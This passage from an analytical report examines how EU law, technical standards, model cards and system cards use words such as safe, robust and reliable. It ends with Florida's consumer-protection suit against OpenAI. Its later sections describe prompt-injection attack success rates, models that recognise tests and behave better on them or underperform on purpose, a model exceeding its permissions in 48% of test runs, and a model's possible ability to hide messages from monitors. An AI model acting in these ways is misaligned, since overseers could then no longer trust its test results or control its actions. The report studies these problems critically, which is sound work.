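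This is sensible engineering, but until a sector has its profile, buyers can't assume that a presumption of conformity for robustness covers the same conditions for every product. One maker could choose accuracy in fog and another accuracy after a camera fault. If both justified the choice properly, each could have the presumption without evidence about the other's conditions.

### Security certificates that include accidents

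The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 created a system for certifying digital products and services. One of its aims is to protect data against "accidental or unauthorised" loss or alteration, and its definition of a cyber threat includes any circumstance or event that could damage a system. A flood in a server room is therefore a cyber threat, even without an attacker. The AI Act's cybersecurity requirement in Article 15(5) concerns attackers, while errors and faults come under robustness in Article 15(4).

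Article 42(2) of the AI Act connects the two laws. If a high-risk AI system has a certificate under a scheme cited in the Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but only "in so far as" the certificate covers them. A statement of conformity, which a maker can issue for its own low-risk product, can have the same effect.

Suppose a hospital's diagnostic system has a certificate based on two groups of tests, one showing that patient records survive a power cut and the other that outsiders cannot log in. The login tests can support a presumption about unauthorized access. The power-cut tests concern robustness, which Article 42(2) does not mention, so they support no presumption about it. The maker can still submit them as ordinary evidence. Neither group covers adversarial examples, such as a scan altered to hide a tumour, so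 the maker needs separate evidence for that threat even though the certificate has "cybersecurity" in its title.

The limit in Article 42(2) works well if the reader checks what the certificate covers. A sales brochure that shortens the claim to "cybersecurity certified under EU law" leaves out what a buyer needs to know to check this.

*Qualified Cross-References as a Verification Method* (Fabiano, 2026) uses this link as an example of why a list of related laws is not enough. Other EU product laws use the same certification framework in other ways, so a certificate's effect depends on which law applies. While building a database of 14 laws around the AI Act, Fabiano described each link from one law's side and then worked it out again from the other's. The check found six wrong article numbers and three inaccurate descriptions of a link's legal effect.

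Specialists make such mistakes elsewhere too. *AI Agents Under EU Law* places the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15(4), the paragraph on robustness. That number was right in the Commission's 2021 proposal, but the final Act added an earlier paragraph, which moved the requirement to 15(5). A compliance officer who looked up 15(4) would find backup plans rather than defences against attackers.

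### Risk to the company or to other people?

The ISO/IEC standards for managing AI build on ISO 31000, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives, while in the AI Act risk means possible harm. The JRC considers this difference fundamental. It found that international standards tend to protect the objectives of organizations that use AI, whereas the Act requires makers to address risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

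An invented example shows how the results can diverge. A company's recruitment software wrongly rejects 3,000 qualified applicants a year because of their age. The company thinks it has a 1% chance of losing a lawsuit that would cost €2 million, so the expected loss is

0.01 × €2,000,000 = €20,000

Repairing the software would cost €100,000. If the company counts only its own money, it can rationally accept the risk and leave the software unrepaired. But the AI Act covers risks to the applicants, and their harm is the same whether or not anyone sues.

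ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the best-known standard of this kind. It describes a management system, the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organization controls its work with AI. The Commission explains on its website that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management that the Act requires, and that it therefore asked for a new European standard, which became EN 18286. *AI Agents Under EU Law* says that ISO/IEC 42001 manages risk to the organization, while the European standard manages risk to people outside it.

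That overstates the point a little. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organizations to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies, and take the results into account. The recruitment company could not honestly obtain a certificate without considering the effects on applicants. But the standard lets the company set its own criteria for acceptable risk, whereas a public authority can reject those criteria under the Act. JRC's more cautious wording ("tend to focus") describes the standard more accurately, and JRC also suggests that the European standard could reuse some clauses from ISO/IEC 42001.

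In November 2024 Amazon Web Services announced a certificate for its AI management system and listed the services the certificate covered, including Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use language models. In January 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced its own certificate under a headline about certification "for responsible AI". Both companies correctly said that auditors had certified a management system. Still, a hurried reader could take Amazon's list to mean that auditors had tested Bedrock's answers, or Anthropic's headline to mean that they had tested Claude's behaviour.

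Auditors examine whether the organization follows the required procedures. They may look at how it tests its models, but they do not certify that a model gives safe answers. A hurried reader can mistake this claim about the organization for one about its product.

ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to certification bodies that audit management systems of any kind, requires them to stop clients from implying that the certificate covers a product or service. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems. These rules forbid a label reading "certified safe" on a chatbot, but they do less to prevent readers from misunderstanding a truthful announcement. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 brings no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, however the company describes it.

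### An operating system at the highest grade

Makers of chips and operating systems for cars often obtain certificates under ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctions. The standard grades safety requirements with an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. To set the grade, engineers rate a hazardous event by its severity (1 to 3), how often cars are in the relevant situation (1 to 4) and how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm (1 to 3). The standard's lookup table amounts to adding the three numbers:

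| Sum of the ratings | Grade |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | Ordinary quality management |

If a car's steering suddenly jerks at motorway speed, for example, the ratings are 3, 4 and 3, and the function needs ASIL D. An operating system has no such ratings, because it doesn't control anything in a car until a carmaker builds it in. Its supplier therefore assumes some customer will need ASIL D and develops it as a safety element out of context.

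BlackBerry's QNX OS for Safety has an ASIL D certificate from the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, and BlackBerry promotes the system as a base for driver assistance and automated driving. The certificate is valuable to a carmaker because it means that an independent assessor examined how BlackBerry developed the software and whether, for instance, a crashing music app can overwrite the memory that the brakes use. For a chip, the assessor also looks at random hardware failures. At ASIL D, the usual target for a complete function is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, and the chip may account for only part of that rate.

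None of this concerns how a neural network classifies camera images. SMIRK's pedestrian detector would still mistake pyramids for people if it ran on an ASIL D operating system, and the operating system would send the false detection to the brakes on time and uncorrupted.

Nvidia's wording shows how a claim's scope can widen. In January 2025 the chipmaker announced that Drive AGX Hyperion, its platform for automated vehicles, had passed safety assessments by TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland. Further down, the announcement listed separate results. TÜV SÜD had certified Nvidia's engineering processes under a cybersecurity standard. The operating system conformed to ISO 26262 at ASIL D but had not yet received its certificate. TÜV Rheinland had assessed the driving software against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronic systems.

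Each of these statements is specific enough for an engineer to check. The opening sentence combines them into a claim about the whole platform, and a reader who stopped there could think that two testing companies had found the automated driving safe. Investors and car buyers have no duty to check further, but a carmaker's safety engineers are unlikely to stop there, because ISO 26262 requires them to check the supplier's assumptions and ISO 21448 requires them to look for hazards that can arise without a malfunction.

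The law also offers some protection. The AI Act leaves cars largely to the EU's vehicle approval rules, so an ISO 26262 certificate does not create a presumption of conformity with Article 15. Under the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, an approval authority examines the whole driving system, including how it handles traffic when nothing has broken. The operating system's certificate can be part of the evidence for that examination, but it cannot replace the rest.

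### Safer than which model, and at what?

The Commission has not asked for harmonised standards for general-purpose models. Instead, it points developers to a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter, which covers the most powerful models, allows developers to do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than another. Developers normally have to let independent evaluators test a model before release and give some of them free access afterwards. The main reduction is that developers can skip both steps for any risk on which the model passes the comparison.

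The comparison starts with a "safe reference model". A model can qualify if it has gone through the code's full risk assessment and its developer has judged the risk acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. The developer must also know the model well, including its architecture, capabilities and safety measures, and have no other good reason to doubt that the risk is acceptable.

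The new model then has to meet three conditions. The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm in question. It knows of no difference in design, behaviour, access or safety measures that is likely to increase the risk. And on every relevant benchmark b,

score of the new model on b ≤ score of the reference model on b

apart from a negligible margin of error. The code also lets developers disregard small gains in capability that do not materially raise the risk.

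For example, a reference model might score 60, 45 and 30 on three tests of dangerous biological knowledge, and a new model 55, 44 and 33. The new model's average is lower (44 against 45), but it scores three points more on the third test, so it fails the condition unless the developer can show that the gain makes no material difference. The condition is stricter than a comparison of averages, which many safety benchmarks report.

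On these benchmarks, a lower score counts towards a model being "safer", because the tests measure abilities that could help somebody cause a catastrophe. The developer compares the models separately for each systemic risk, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over the model, or large-scale cyberattacks. A small model that performs poorly on biology may pass the comparison for weapons and still give patients worse medical advice than the reference model. A customer who read "similarly safe or safer" in a brochure that didn't name the risk would probably assume that the medical advice was at least as good.

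To guard against careless comparisons, the code requires developers to leave a safety margin for measurement error and for anything they do not know about the reference model. If that model loses its status, they have six months to find another suitable reference or carry out the steps they skipped. But developers make the initial judgment about both models, and the comparison removes the need for evaluators who might have disagreed.

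### Must a court use the engineers' meaning?

A lawyer could reply that a technical definition cannot by itself set the meaning of a term in EU law, because the EU's Court of Justice gives such terms an "autonomous" meaning, which is the same in every member state. If a law does not define a word, the court looks at its usual meaning, its context and the purpose of the law. The court could therefore interpret "robustness" in Article 15 without adopting any ISO/IEC definition.

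Alitalia cancelled a flight from Vienna because of an engine defect and refused to compensate a passenger, Friederike Wallentin-Hermann. Airlines do not have to pay if "extraordinary circumstances" caused the cancellation and they took all reasonable measures. In 2008 the court held that a technical defect is not normally extraordinary, since dealing with defects is part of running an airline. It added that meeting the minimum maintenance rules did not in itself prove that the airline had taken all reasonable measures.

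The court also ruled on harmonised standards in 2016. An Irish builder, James Elliott Construction, had bought crushed rock for a building in Dublin, and the floors and walls later cracked. The court held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is part of EU law, so the court may interpret it. It also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the rock was good enough under the contract of sale. A company that buys an AI system could make the same argument against a supplier that relies on a presumption of conformity.

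Guidance from the Commission has even less legal force. Its guidelines on general-purpose models treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. *AI Agents Under EU Law* points out that a court could choose other criteria. The code of practice does not bind courts either, so a judge deciding whether a developer had properly assessed a systemic risk could disagree with a finding of "similarly safe".

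The lawyer is right that a judge has the final say, but thousands of decisions will never reach one. Auditors, procurement officers and makers will work from the text of the standard, and an authority that believes the legal meaning is broader has to prove that a system does not comply. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague match between the standard's clauses and the law weakens the presumption of conformity and makes litigation more likely.

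If a member state or the European Parliament thinks that a cited standard does not meet the legal requirements, it can object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation. This is quicker than a lawsuit, but somebody first has to notice that the standard and the law differ in meaning, which is easier for people who can read the standard. In 2024, in a case about toy safety, the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required the Commission to give two non-profit organizations access to the harmonised standards they had requested.

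## What do model cards mean by safe, robust and reliable?

People who buy an AI model usually start with what its developer has published about it, and the most detailed public document is often a model card or system card. In a 2019 paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues proposed the model card, a one- or two-page record to accompany every released model. Its nine headings included intended use, evaluation data and caveats.

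"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes an example card for a program that detects smiles in photographs, with errors reported separately by age and sex. When the program labelled somebody as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. An overall accuracy figure would have hidden this difference. The card's nine headings cover the object, property, conditions and evidence of an assurance claim. None of them specifies how low an error rate has to be before the model is fit for use, so readers have to set that threshold themselves.

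A system card describes a product, including the filters and rules around the model. OpenAI published one for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and another for GPT-4 in 2023. Academics have suggested stricter versions. In *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, Samadi mentions one built around an accountability benchmark and another that would connect hazards to the controls meant to contain them.

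Developers do not use the two names consistently. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists more than 50 cards and calls them "simple, structured overviews". The company publishes its fuller risk assessments separately. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long.

### One model, two products

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products built on the same trained model. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called Fable 5 "safe for general use". Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic at first offered it only to selected partners.

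Both products contain the same trained network, so "safe" must describe the network together with its safeguards. A safety engineer would want to use the word this way, but would still object to "general use". A safety case needs a stated use, and "general use" includes everything that members of the public do with a chatbot.

Anthropic's automated tests found a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or helping them with misuse, in Mythos 5. The company expected Fable 5 to behave similarly because the underlying model is the same. That inference is reasonable, since Fable's extra safeguards are unlikely to make it more deceptive. But a buyer should not infer that Mythos is safe because Fable is, since Mythos lacks those safeguards.

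According to Anthropic, Fable 5's safeguards activate in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure doesn't measure how accurate they are. Suppose they activate in 40,000 of a million sessions (4%), and 1,000 of the million are dangerous. Then at least 39,000 of the activations are false alarms, and the safeguards may still have missed some of the dangerous sessions.

Anthropic kept the arrangement for later versions. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer Fable 5.2 to all users, while organizations have to apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the model's benchmark scores with the safeguards on, unless otherwise noted. Those scores are the right ones for customers, who will use the model that way, but anyone assessing what a thief could do with the stolen weights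 needs the scores with the safeguards off.

Safeguards that run on a developer's servers do not come with a model that people download. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the download page for an open-weight model, includes instructions for running it on the user's own computer, where Google cannot block a request or close an account. For the earlier Gemma 3, Google reported running its safety tests without filters, which matches what a downloader gets, and using only English prompts. A clinic in Lisbon that installed Gemma 3 would need to repeat the tests in Portuguese before relying on the results.

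### A barrier against misuse

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards for three models released in July as "our most robust yet". xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that the company improved robustness by making the model refuse requests likely to lead to harm and by preventing "adversarial requests" from getting round its safeguards. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers jailbreaks in a chapter on "Adversarial Robustness", under the heading "Misuse Safeguards".

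In these documents, robustness means that a safeguard holds up when people try to misuse the model. The passages do not cover unfamiliar data, broken sensors or users' typing mistakes. An EU official who knows Article 15 of the AI Act would expect evidence about errors and faults under "robustness" but would find evidence about attackers. A researcher who studies adversarial examples would recognize the attackers but would not find the limit b on how far they may change the input. A jailbreak writer can change the entire prompt, so a certified radius of the kind Cohen and colleagues calculate would be of little use here.

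xAI adds that its measures "curtail a majority of the risk", and concludes that the model overall presents a "low risk" of malicious use and loss of control. A reduction of 51% is a majority, and it leaves nearly half of the risk in place. Whether the remainder is low depends on how large the risk was before, and an engineer would want that figure first.

xAI's later *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) raises a question about the object. Customers can run Grok 4.20 as a single agent or as several working together, but xAI ran its evaluations in single-agent mode unless it states otherwise. An assessor of a braking system would not accept tests of one controller as evidence about four controllers that exchange messages without an argument that the results carry over. The card's definition of safety is also narrower than an engineer's. xAI assesses the model's "safety profile" on two axes, malicious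 use and loss of control, so a wrong dose in an answer to a well-meaning nurse would fall on neither.

### Safer than the last one

Many safety claims on model cards are comparisons with an older model from the same company. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports safety scores as changes from the previous model, measured with automated tests. Developers need such figures to check that an update has not made anything worse. The figures are less useful to a buyer, who cannot tell whether a drop of two percentage points in violations of the content rules is a fall from 10% to 8% or from 2.5% to 0.5%, and cannot use it to compare the model with another company's.

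OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios", based on difficult requests from real use and from people hired or invited to attack the model. It also reports a Pareto improvement on two measures, safe handling of unsafe requests and avoidance of needless refusals, which means that one got better without the other getting worse. This is a stronger result than a refusal rate alone, but it does not show that either model is safe enough for a particular job.

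Doubts about an older model also weaken any safety argument that relies on comparison with it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) argues that the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had rated as posing "very low" alignment risk, and that it shows no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic's later *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk as "low", and attributes this rating to Anthropic's increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Varshney would call this epistemic uncertainty, and it counts against safety under his definition even if the new models behave no worse than Fable 5. If the disclosures also make Anthropic less sure about Fable 5, they weaken the argument for Opus 5 too.

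Under the EU's code of practice, the claim "safer than GPT-5.6 Sol" would not be enough by itself, because the developer would have to compare the models on each systemic risk separately.

### What a score of 99.9% leaves over

Imagine a card which reports that a chatbot gives a safe response to 99.9% of harmful requests. If users send 1.2 million such requests a week, the number of unsafe responses is

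1,200,000 × (1 − 0.999) = 1,200 a week

The percentage is the same for 1,200 insulting jokes as for 1,199 insulting jokes and one working recipe for nerve gas. Yu and colleagues found that few safety benchmarks record severity.

The figure of 1,200 is also only an estimate. If the developer tested 5,000 prompts and found five unsafe responses, the usual 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.03% to 0.23%. That corresponds to between 390 and 2,800 unsafe responses a week, assuming the test prompts resemble what users send.

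An engineer who tried to place the score on the IEC 61508 scale would get contradictory answers, depending on whether they counted failures across the whole service or per user. The whole service produces about seven unsafe responses an hour. The lowest level, SIL 1, permits fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, so the service's rate is about 700,000 times that limit. But if each of the 1.2 million requests comes from a different person who sends one a week, each person gets an unsafe response about once in 1,000 weeks, or 19 years. That is about 0.000006 an hour, which is within the SIL 1 range.

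Neither calculation would qualify the chatbot for a SIL, partly because many unsafe responses would not count as dangerous failures. The two answers differ only because one covers a single user, which is what matters to a parent deciding whether a teenager may use the chatbot, and the other covers all users, which is what matters to a health ministry responsible for everybody in the country.

### Attackers who try again

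A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in a web page, email or file, which an AI agent may obey as if its user had written it. Anthropic's November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that attackers using one set of these attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within 100.

A launch slide could present the first figure as "95% robust" and a critic could present the last as "37% robust", and both would be quoting the same test correctly. The figures also contain information that neither of them would convey. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be

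1 − 0.953^10 = 38% and 1 − 0.953^100 = 99%

The measured rate for 100 attempts is far below 99%, which suggests that the model consistently withstood some attacks and was vulnerable to others from the start. A bank that wants to let an agent read its customers' emails should look at the figure for 100 attempts, because criminals can send as many emails as they like.

Even a good result over many attempts can mislead if the attacks were fixed in advance. Samadi's *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* cites a Google DeepMind report on prompt injection to show that such tests can create false confidence, because real attackers adapt to the defence.

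### Reliable, but how often?

Company pages use the word "reliable" more often than they give a failure rate. Google DeepMind's page *Frontier safety* describes the company's safety framework as a set of protocols that ensure its most advanced models "remain reliable, thoroughly tested, and aligned with human values". An engineer would look for a function, a period and a probability, and that sentence gives none of them. The framework is mainly about detecting capabilities that could cause severe harm, so a model could pass every check in it and still give wrong train times.

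Hallucination rates, which measure how often a model makes things up, are closer to what a buyer means by reliability. In April 2025 OpenAI reported results for its model o3 on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. o3 answered 59% of them correctly and hallucinated on 33%, compared with 47% and 16% for its predecessor, o1. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it gets more right and more wrong.

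If the models made no claim on the remaining questions, o1 held back on 37% of questions and o3 on only 8%. When they answered, o1 was wrong about a quarter of the time and o3 36% of the time. A quiz player who loses nothing by guessing would prefer o3, while a newspaper that prints whatever the model asserts would prefer o1, and both could call their choice the more reliable model. The newspaper would be more sensible to use neither.

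In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". After 100 runs without a failure, for example, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3%, and only for runs like those in the test.

### High, critical and low

Developers also publish judgements about whether a model could help somebody build a weapon or attack a computer network. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement. In OpenAI's framework, "High" refers to a dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards, though an engineer used to safety integrity levels might take it as a sign of dependability. The closest engineering equivalent is the hazard rating that leads to ASIL D, which also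 sets how much care developers must take.

The resemblance doesn't extend to deciding how much care is enough. ASIL D comes with a target failure rate, whereas OpenAI writes that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks and decides for itself what is sufficient. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* gives a good reason for the lack of a number. Its estimates of the harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data, so the company uses them to decide which scenarios deserve the most attention. A regulator who wanted to compare a measured risk with a public limit, as Chauncey Starr did, would have neither the measurement nor the limit.

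Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In November 2026 it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 for biology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the judgement but doubted that tests like these would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. A result below the threshold also depends on how hard the testers tried. Testers who fail to bring out the model's full skill underestimate the danger and can let a dangerous model through, just as an engineer who tests a valve carelessly is more likely to miss a reason to reject it.

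### The claims side by side

The table below breaks down one claim from each of several documents. Each cell draws only on the claim and the lines around it, and the rest of the document may add more.

| Claim | Object | Property | Conditions | Threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Fable 5 is "safe for general use" | Model with safeguards | Fit to offer to everyone | General use | Not stated | Tests in the system card |
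| Anthropic: Opus 5 has no new concerning alignment properties | Trained model | Alignment risk | Tests before release | No worse than Fable 5 | Comparison of the two models |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6's safeguards are "our most robust yet" | Safeguards | Probably resistance to misuse | Use at scale, worldwide | Better than earlier safeguards | The company's assessment |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra is "significantly safer" | Model | Safe handling of requests | Difficult requests from users and testers | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol | Scores on those requests |
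| xAI: Grok 4 Fast presents a "low risk" | Model with safeguards | Malicious use and loss of control | Not stated | "Low" | Refusal and other tests |
| Google DeepMind: Gemini 3.1 Pro's safety scores | Model | Safety performance | Automated tests | The previous model | Changes in score |
| Google DeepMind: its models "remain reliable" | Its most advanced models | Not specified | Not stated | Not stated | A set of protocols |
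| Google, on Gemma 3: few violations of its content rules | Weights without filters | Following content rules | English prompts | Better than earlier Gemma models | The company's tests |

The threshold column is the weakest. Its entries, where there are any, are usually either adjectives or comparisons with an older model. The object column is stronger, because most of these developers distinguish between a model and its safeguards, at least in the card. That distinction is lost when a salesperson shortens "Fable 5 with its safeguards" to "Claude".

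Developers can also get the object of a claim wrong by accident. Two days after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it corrected figures in three places that were labelled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". It also corrected the conditions of one claim, changing the effort setting at which Fable 5 had done best on a benchmark from "max" to "high". Anyone who copied the mislabelled charts on the first day has the wrong model name and can find out only from Anthropic's change log.

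### Models that recognize a test

A language model may work out from the wording of a prompt that it is being tested, and this could change how it behaves. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra discusses findings on this evaluation awareness and on what it calls "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in a section of its chapter on weapons.

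The effect on a score can be large. Let r be the share of tests that a model recognizes, and suppose it behaves perfectly on those and fails with probability q on everything else. The tester then measures a failure rate of

(1 − r) × q

If the model recognizes 90% of the tests and q is 1%, the measured failure rate is 0.1%, and a card could truthfully report a score of 99.9%. In ordinary use there are no tests to recognize, so the chatbot with 1.2 million harmful requests a week would give 12,000 unsafe responses instead of the 1,200 that score implies. These numbers are invented, and recognizing a test does not always change what a model does. But predicting failures in use from a test result requires some estimate of r and its effect.

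The model would have to do worse on purpose to look safe on tests of dangerous skills. A developer who looked for either behaviour and found no sign of it would have better evidence than one who never looked, although a model that hides its reasoning well could also go undetected in the search.

Engineers would list all this among the test conditions. If a system can identify a test as a test, the test has a condition absent in service, much as every SMIRK test image showed daylight. The difference is that Borg and colleagues knew their images showed daylight and could record it.

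### From the card to the announcement

GPT-6 Astra has both a model card and a launch post, so the two can be compared directly. In the post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI calls Astra its "most aligned model" and tells customers they can delegate tasks to it with greater confidence. The post's main figure comes from a new evaluation, based partly on an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The evaluation gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model exceeds its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The post then moves on to Astra's skill at using computers.

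OpenAI published the card on 3 September and expanded its discussion of limitations on 9 September, adding the sentence about observed failures and reliability. It advised readers to consider the results alongside the remaining failures, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. It also clarified which alignment tests it had built after training and how one of them relates to the training and to the Hugging Face incident. This affects how to interpret the 0%, because if a model has trained on situations like those in a test, a perfect score shows that the training worked for that kind of situation but is much weaker evidence about new ones.

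The 0% result still stands. A fall from 48% is a large improvement on the test, and customers worried about this particular behaviour have reason to be pleased. But a customer who read only the post would take "greater confidence" to cover delegation in general. The revised card shows that OpenAI itself does not draw that conclusion from an absence of failures.

Other findings in the card fit awkwardly with the post. According to *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI reports that Astra reaches its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The analysis largely accepts these claims but disputes others, including the claim that Astra cannot hide messages in ordinary-looking text. It also treats some of the model's apparently better behaviour as a possible warning sign. A model that has really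 improved and one that has learned what testers want would both score well, so the behaviour alone does not show which of these Astra is. Because Astra is also harder to monitor, the question is harder to settle by other means.

Reports about a model sometimes repeat the developer's caveats along with its safety claims. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* quoted the words "safe for general use" in its coverage of Fable 5, and also included Anthropic's warning that the safeguards are imperfect and can interfere with legitimate work.

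### What audits of the cards have found

In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Someone downloading a model could therefore usually learn how it was made, but often not how well it worked or where it failed. Most of these cards came from small teams and individuals, so the result does not describe the long documents of the largest companies.

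Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what seven developers had documented about one model each. On biological and chemical risks, it credited Anthropic with a high level of detail and more than ten evaluations for Claude 4 Opus, and Google DeepMind with a moderate level of detail for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found no such evaluations for DeepSeek's R1. A regulator has nothing to check when an evaluation is missing, though its absence is not evidence that the model is dangerous.

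The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. In December 2025 it reported that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall came from the researchers making the indicators harder to meet and adding companies. The index also covers much more than model cards.

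Companies sometimes release a model before publishing its card. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, although the company had promised at a summit in Seoul to publish its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. A spokesperson said the model had been through "assurance evaluations" and that documents were "forthcoming". People deciding whether to use the model that week knew which model and property the claim was about, but could not see any evidence for it.

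When the card appeared, the AI governance expert Kevin Bankston criticized it as meagre. Google told Fortune that it would publish a fuller safety report once for each model family. Bankston worried that this could leave out versions adapted for tasks such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original. Meta's card for Llama 4 drew similar criticism, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Documentation quality has since varied more between products than these episodes suggest. Google's long report on Gemini 4 Argon, for example, is a different kind of document from the card that Bankston criticized.

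Even longer cards can leave out important evidence. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examined how test results become public statements about safety in eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, along with the companies' safety frameworks. It is a close reading of a small sample and does not measure how common any fault is. It observes that the evidence that matters most to a release decision may stay inside the company. An assessor of a railway signal can ask for the test logs and refuse approval without them, but most readers of a system card can only decide how far to trust the developer's summary.

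## Have such claims misled buyers or regulators?

Most readers of a system card cannot check it, but state attorneys general and federal agencies can demand documents and sue. Their complaints, settlements and letters are a good place to look for actual misreadings, because they give both a company's claim and an official's account of what that claim conveyed to the public.

A record documents a misreading only if it shows what the maker meant, what a real reader took the claim to mean, and that the two differed because a word such as "safe" or "reliable" was ambiguous. For example, suppose a chatbot's maker calls it "99.9% reliable", meaning that the service is online 99.9% of the time, and a hospital's purchasing officer writes in a memo that 99.9% of its answers are correct. Records of both would meet this standard. The maker could do more damage than a misunderstanding would by claiming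 99.9% when the service was online only 90% of the time, or by breaking a promise to test every update that both sides had understood, but neither depends on an ambiguous word.

Under consumer law, Florida's courts call a statement deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer and leave that person worse off. The state can win without producing anyone who was misled, and it can also win because a number was false, so a judgment against a company would not by itself prove that somebody misread its claim.

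### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The complaint opens with a screenshot in which OpenAI describes its parental controls as "Built with safety in mind", and Uthmeier begins his reply with "Not so", according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026).

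The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts. Only two, on deceptive practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, depend mainly on what OpenAI told the public. The others also cover matters such as ChatGPT's design, the collection of children's data and a failure to warn users. Florida cites a LinkedIn advertisement that, according to PPC Land, promised parents "always-on teen safety protections".

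| OpenAI's words | What they literally assert | What Florida takes them to convey |
|---|---|---|
| "Built with safety in mind" | The developers considered safety | Florida simply denies it |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | The company gives priority to reducing harm | ChatGPT is safe to use |
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | ChatGPT reduces some dangers to teenagers without anyone changing the settings | ChatGPT is safe for teenagers |
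| "always-on teen safety protections" | Protections exist and stay on | ChatGPT is safe for teenagers |

OpenAI's meaning in the second statement is on record because the same web page defines safety as "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones". By that definition, a company can practise safety and still have a product that harms some users. Florida nevertheless lists the statement among what it calls OpenAI's false assurances that ChatGPT is safe to use, which treats a description of the company's efforts as a claim about its product.

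The claim about teenagers is harder to defend as a description of effort, because it concerns what happens to them. "Helps" still makes it a weak claim, since seat belts help keep passengers safe even though some passengers who wear them die. The words "by default" may mislead more, because a parent could easily take them to cover any teenager who opens ChatGPT, including one whose age is unknown. Florida alleges that the free version does not check users' ages, and that parents get alerts only if the family has linked its accounts.

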